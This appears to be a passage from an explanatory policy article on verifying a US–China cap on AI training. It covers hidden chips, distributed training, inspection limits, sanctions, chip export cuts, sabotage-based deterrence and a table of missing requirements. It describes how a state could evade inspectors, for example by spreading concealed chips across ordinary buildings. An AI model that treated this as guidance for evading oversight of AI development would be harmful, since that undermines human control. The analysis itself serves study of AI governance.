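Scher and colleagues hope to prevent this by banning research that makes training cheaper. If the ban worked perfectly, the limits could stay where they are. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could keep a given ability out of everyone's reach indefinitely. They would instead use inspections to make sure governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Rules on making chips could gain more time, but would have major drawbacks.

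The two groups therefore need verification to last for very different periods. A few years of reliable checks would be enough for someone who wants time to repair hospitals' software, but not for someone who wants to halt superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, which might take decades.

### What inspectors would struggle to see

Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. If owners failed to declare one per cent of those, inspectors would have to find about 40,000 chips. Only 1,000 H100s would be enough to break the training ban within a month. The draft agreement gives each country 120 days to find and list its clusters. Sales records, customs files and interviews with data-centre technicians would help, but each government would run its own search, even if it wanted to hide chips.

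Distributed training makes hidden chips more useful. A state could put a few hundred in each of several ordinary-looking buildings and connect them. The draft agreement would restrict research on such methods, but a state already cheating on the training limit would have little reason to obey the research rule.

New research is even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and a few hundred people may matter most. Intelligence agencies could follow the careers of many of them. Since the draft agreement allows only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs, an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research. But three people with a whiteboard and ordinary computers could still find a better algorithm, and inspectors might learn of it only when somebody tried it on a larger scale.

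The draft agreement lets people keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded, and tries to prevent only large improvements. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence without more training. They also warned that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an old one is not doing dangerous research.

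By September 2026, according to Amodei, AI systems were doing much more of the work of building their successors. A cap on training would still stop the last step, training the successor. But inspectors would now also need to know what the permitted models were working on, and companies would have to reveal far more about their customers and their own research.

### Sanctions and chip supplies

Even reliable inspectors cannot punish a country that breaks an agreement. When the IAEA finds a serious violation, it reports the country to other governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto sanctions there, so neither has to fear them.

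Most alarms will probably be less clear than the discovery of a secret data centre. A power reading may be inconsistent because a sensor broke, for example. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then carrying out a focused investigation and closer checks. If doubts remained, the other side could ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster before imposing any penalty. Baker and colleagues would also require cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that failed to report a large violation could then expect others to conclude that it was involved.

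Sanctions work best against a country that needs trade more than it wants the forbidden technology. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed. China and the United States could each seriously damage the other's economy with sanctions, but they would also hurt their own, and each might doubt that the other would keep them in place.

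A threat to cut off chips is more targeted, since it affects what the agreement restricts. AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years, so a country that lost its suppliers would gradually fall behind. The threat could work well against a country that imports all its chips. It would work less well against China as China's chip industry grows, and hardly at all against the United States unless Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined in.

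A supply cut also works slowly. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. To reduce this danger, the draft agreement would let its council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Locks inside the chips would work much faster, but they require the secure hardware that engineers do not yet have.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrent that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covertly hacking its training runs to spoil them, then perhaps by attacking its power supplies or data centres. They think the great powers are already roughly in this position and could make it more stable by agreeing on what each kind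 of attack means and by building data centres far from cities.

The proposal does not depend on goodwill, and it can restrain a country that would never admit foreign inspectors. The draft agreement puts the idea in more legal terms. A state that attacks a dangerous project must say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression.

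Such threats could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state has the most reason to attack when its rival cannot credibly promise not to use powerful AI to dominate it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state that wants to stop an AI project has to attack first.

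A government would also have to know when to attack. Nobody can say exactly when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance, and a government that waits for certainty may act too late. If it acts on a bad intelligence report, it may bomb a company that was training a chatbot. An attack can also destroy the chips but leave a copy of the model elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States still decided to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. This suggests that sabotage delays a determined state but doesn't make it give up. Unlike China or the United States, Iran also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

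Sabotage cannot replace verification, because a state can attack only the projects it has found. The threat of sabotage may also make verification harder, because a government that expects an attack on its data centres has good reason to spread them out and hide their locations, even from foreign inspectors.

### What any agreement would need

An agreement to cap AI training would need more than a numerical limit and a promise to observe it. The table compares the main requirements with what exists as of early December 2026.

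| Requirement | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| A limit that inspectors can measure | Partly. Engineers can count operations, but nobody knows which total is dangerous |
| A list of chips that both governments trust | No |
| Access for inspectors to American and Chinese data centres | No |
| Checks that protect secrets from a hostile state | Only as early pilots and designs |
| Protected ways for employees to report violations to inspectors | No, but governments could set them up quickly |
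| A procedure for lowering limits as algorithms improve | Only in drafts |
| Penalties strong enough to restrain both the United States and China | Doubtful |
| Two governments that both want the limit | No |

The last requirement affects most of the others, because inspectors cannot enter a data centre or compile a shared list of chips until both governments want them to. But if a government starts work on the hardware only once it is frightened, the hardware may not be ready for several more years.

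Governments could start with a threshold higher than 16 chips. The partial test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear explosions because nobody could detect them reliably. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only data centres with more than 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, and extend to smaller ones as inspectors improved. It would not restrict smaller secret projects, so it would suit people who want to slow the most advanced AI development better than people who think one hidden project could kill everyone.

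The two governments could also test the verification methods before agreeing on any limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about whether they could measure the explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

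American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with a few hundred old chips and a public model. One team would declare one training job and secretly run a second, and the other team would try to detect the hidden job. They would risk few secrets, and both governments would learn how much cheating their inspectors would miss.
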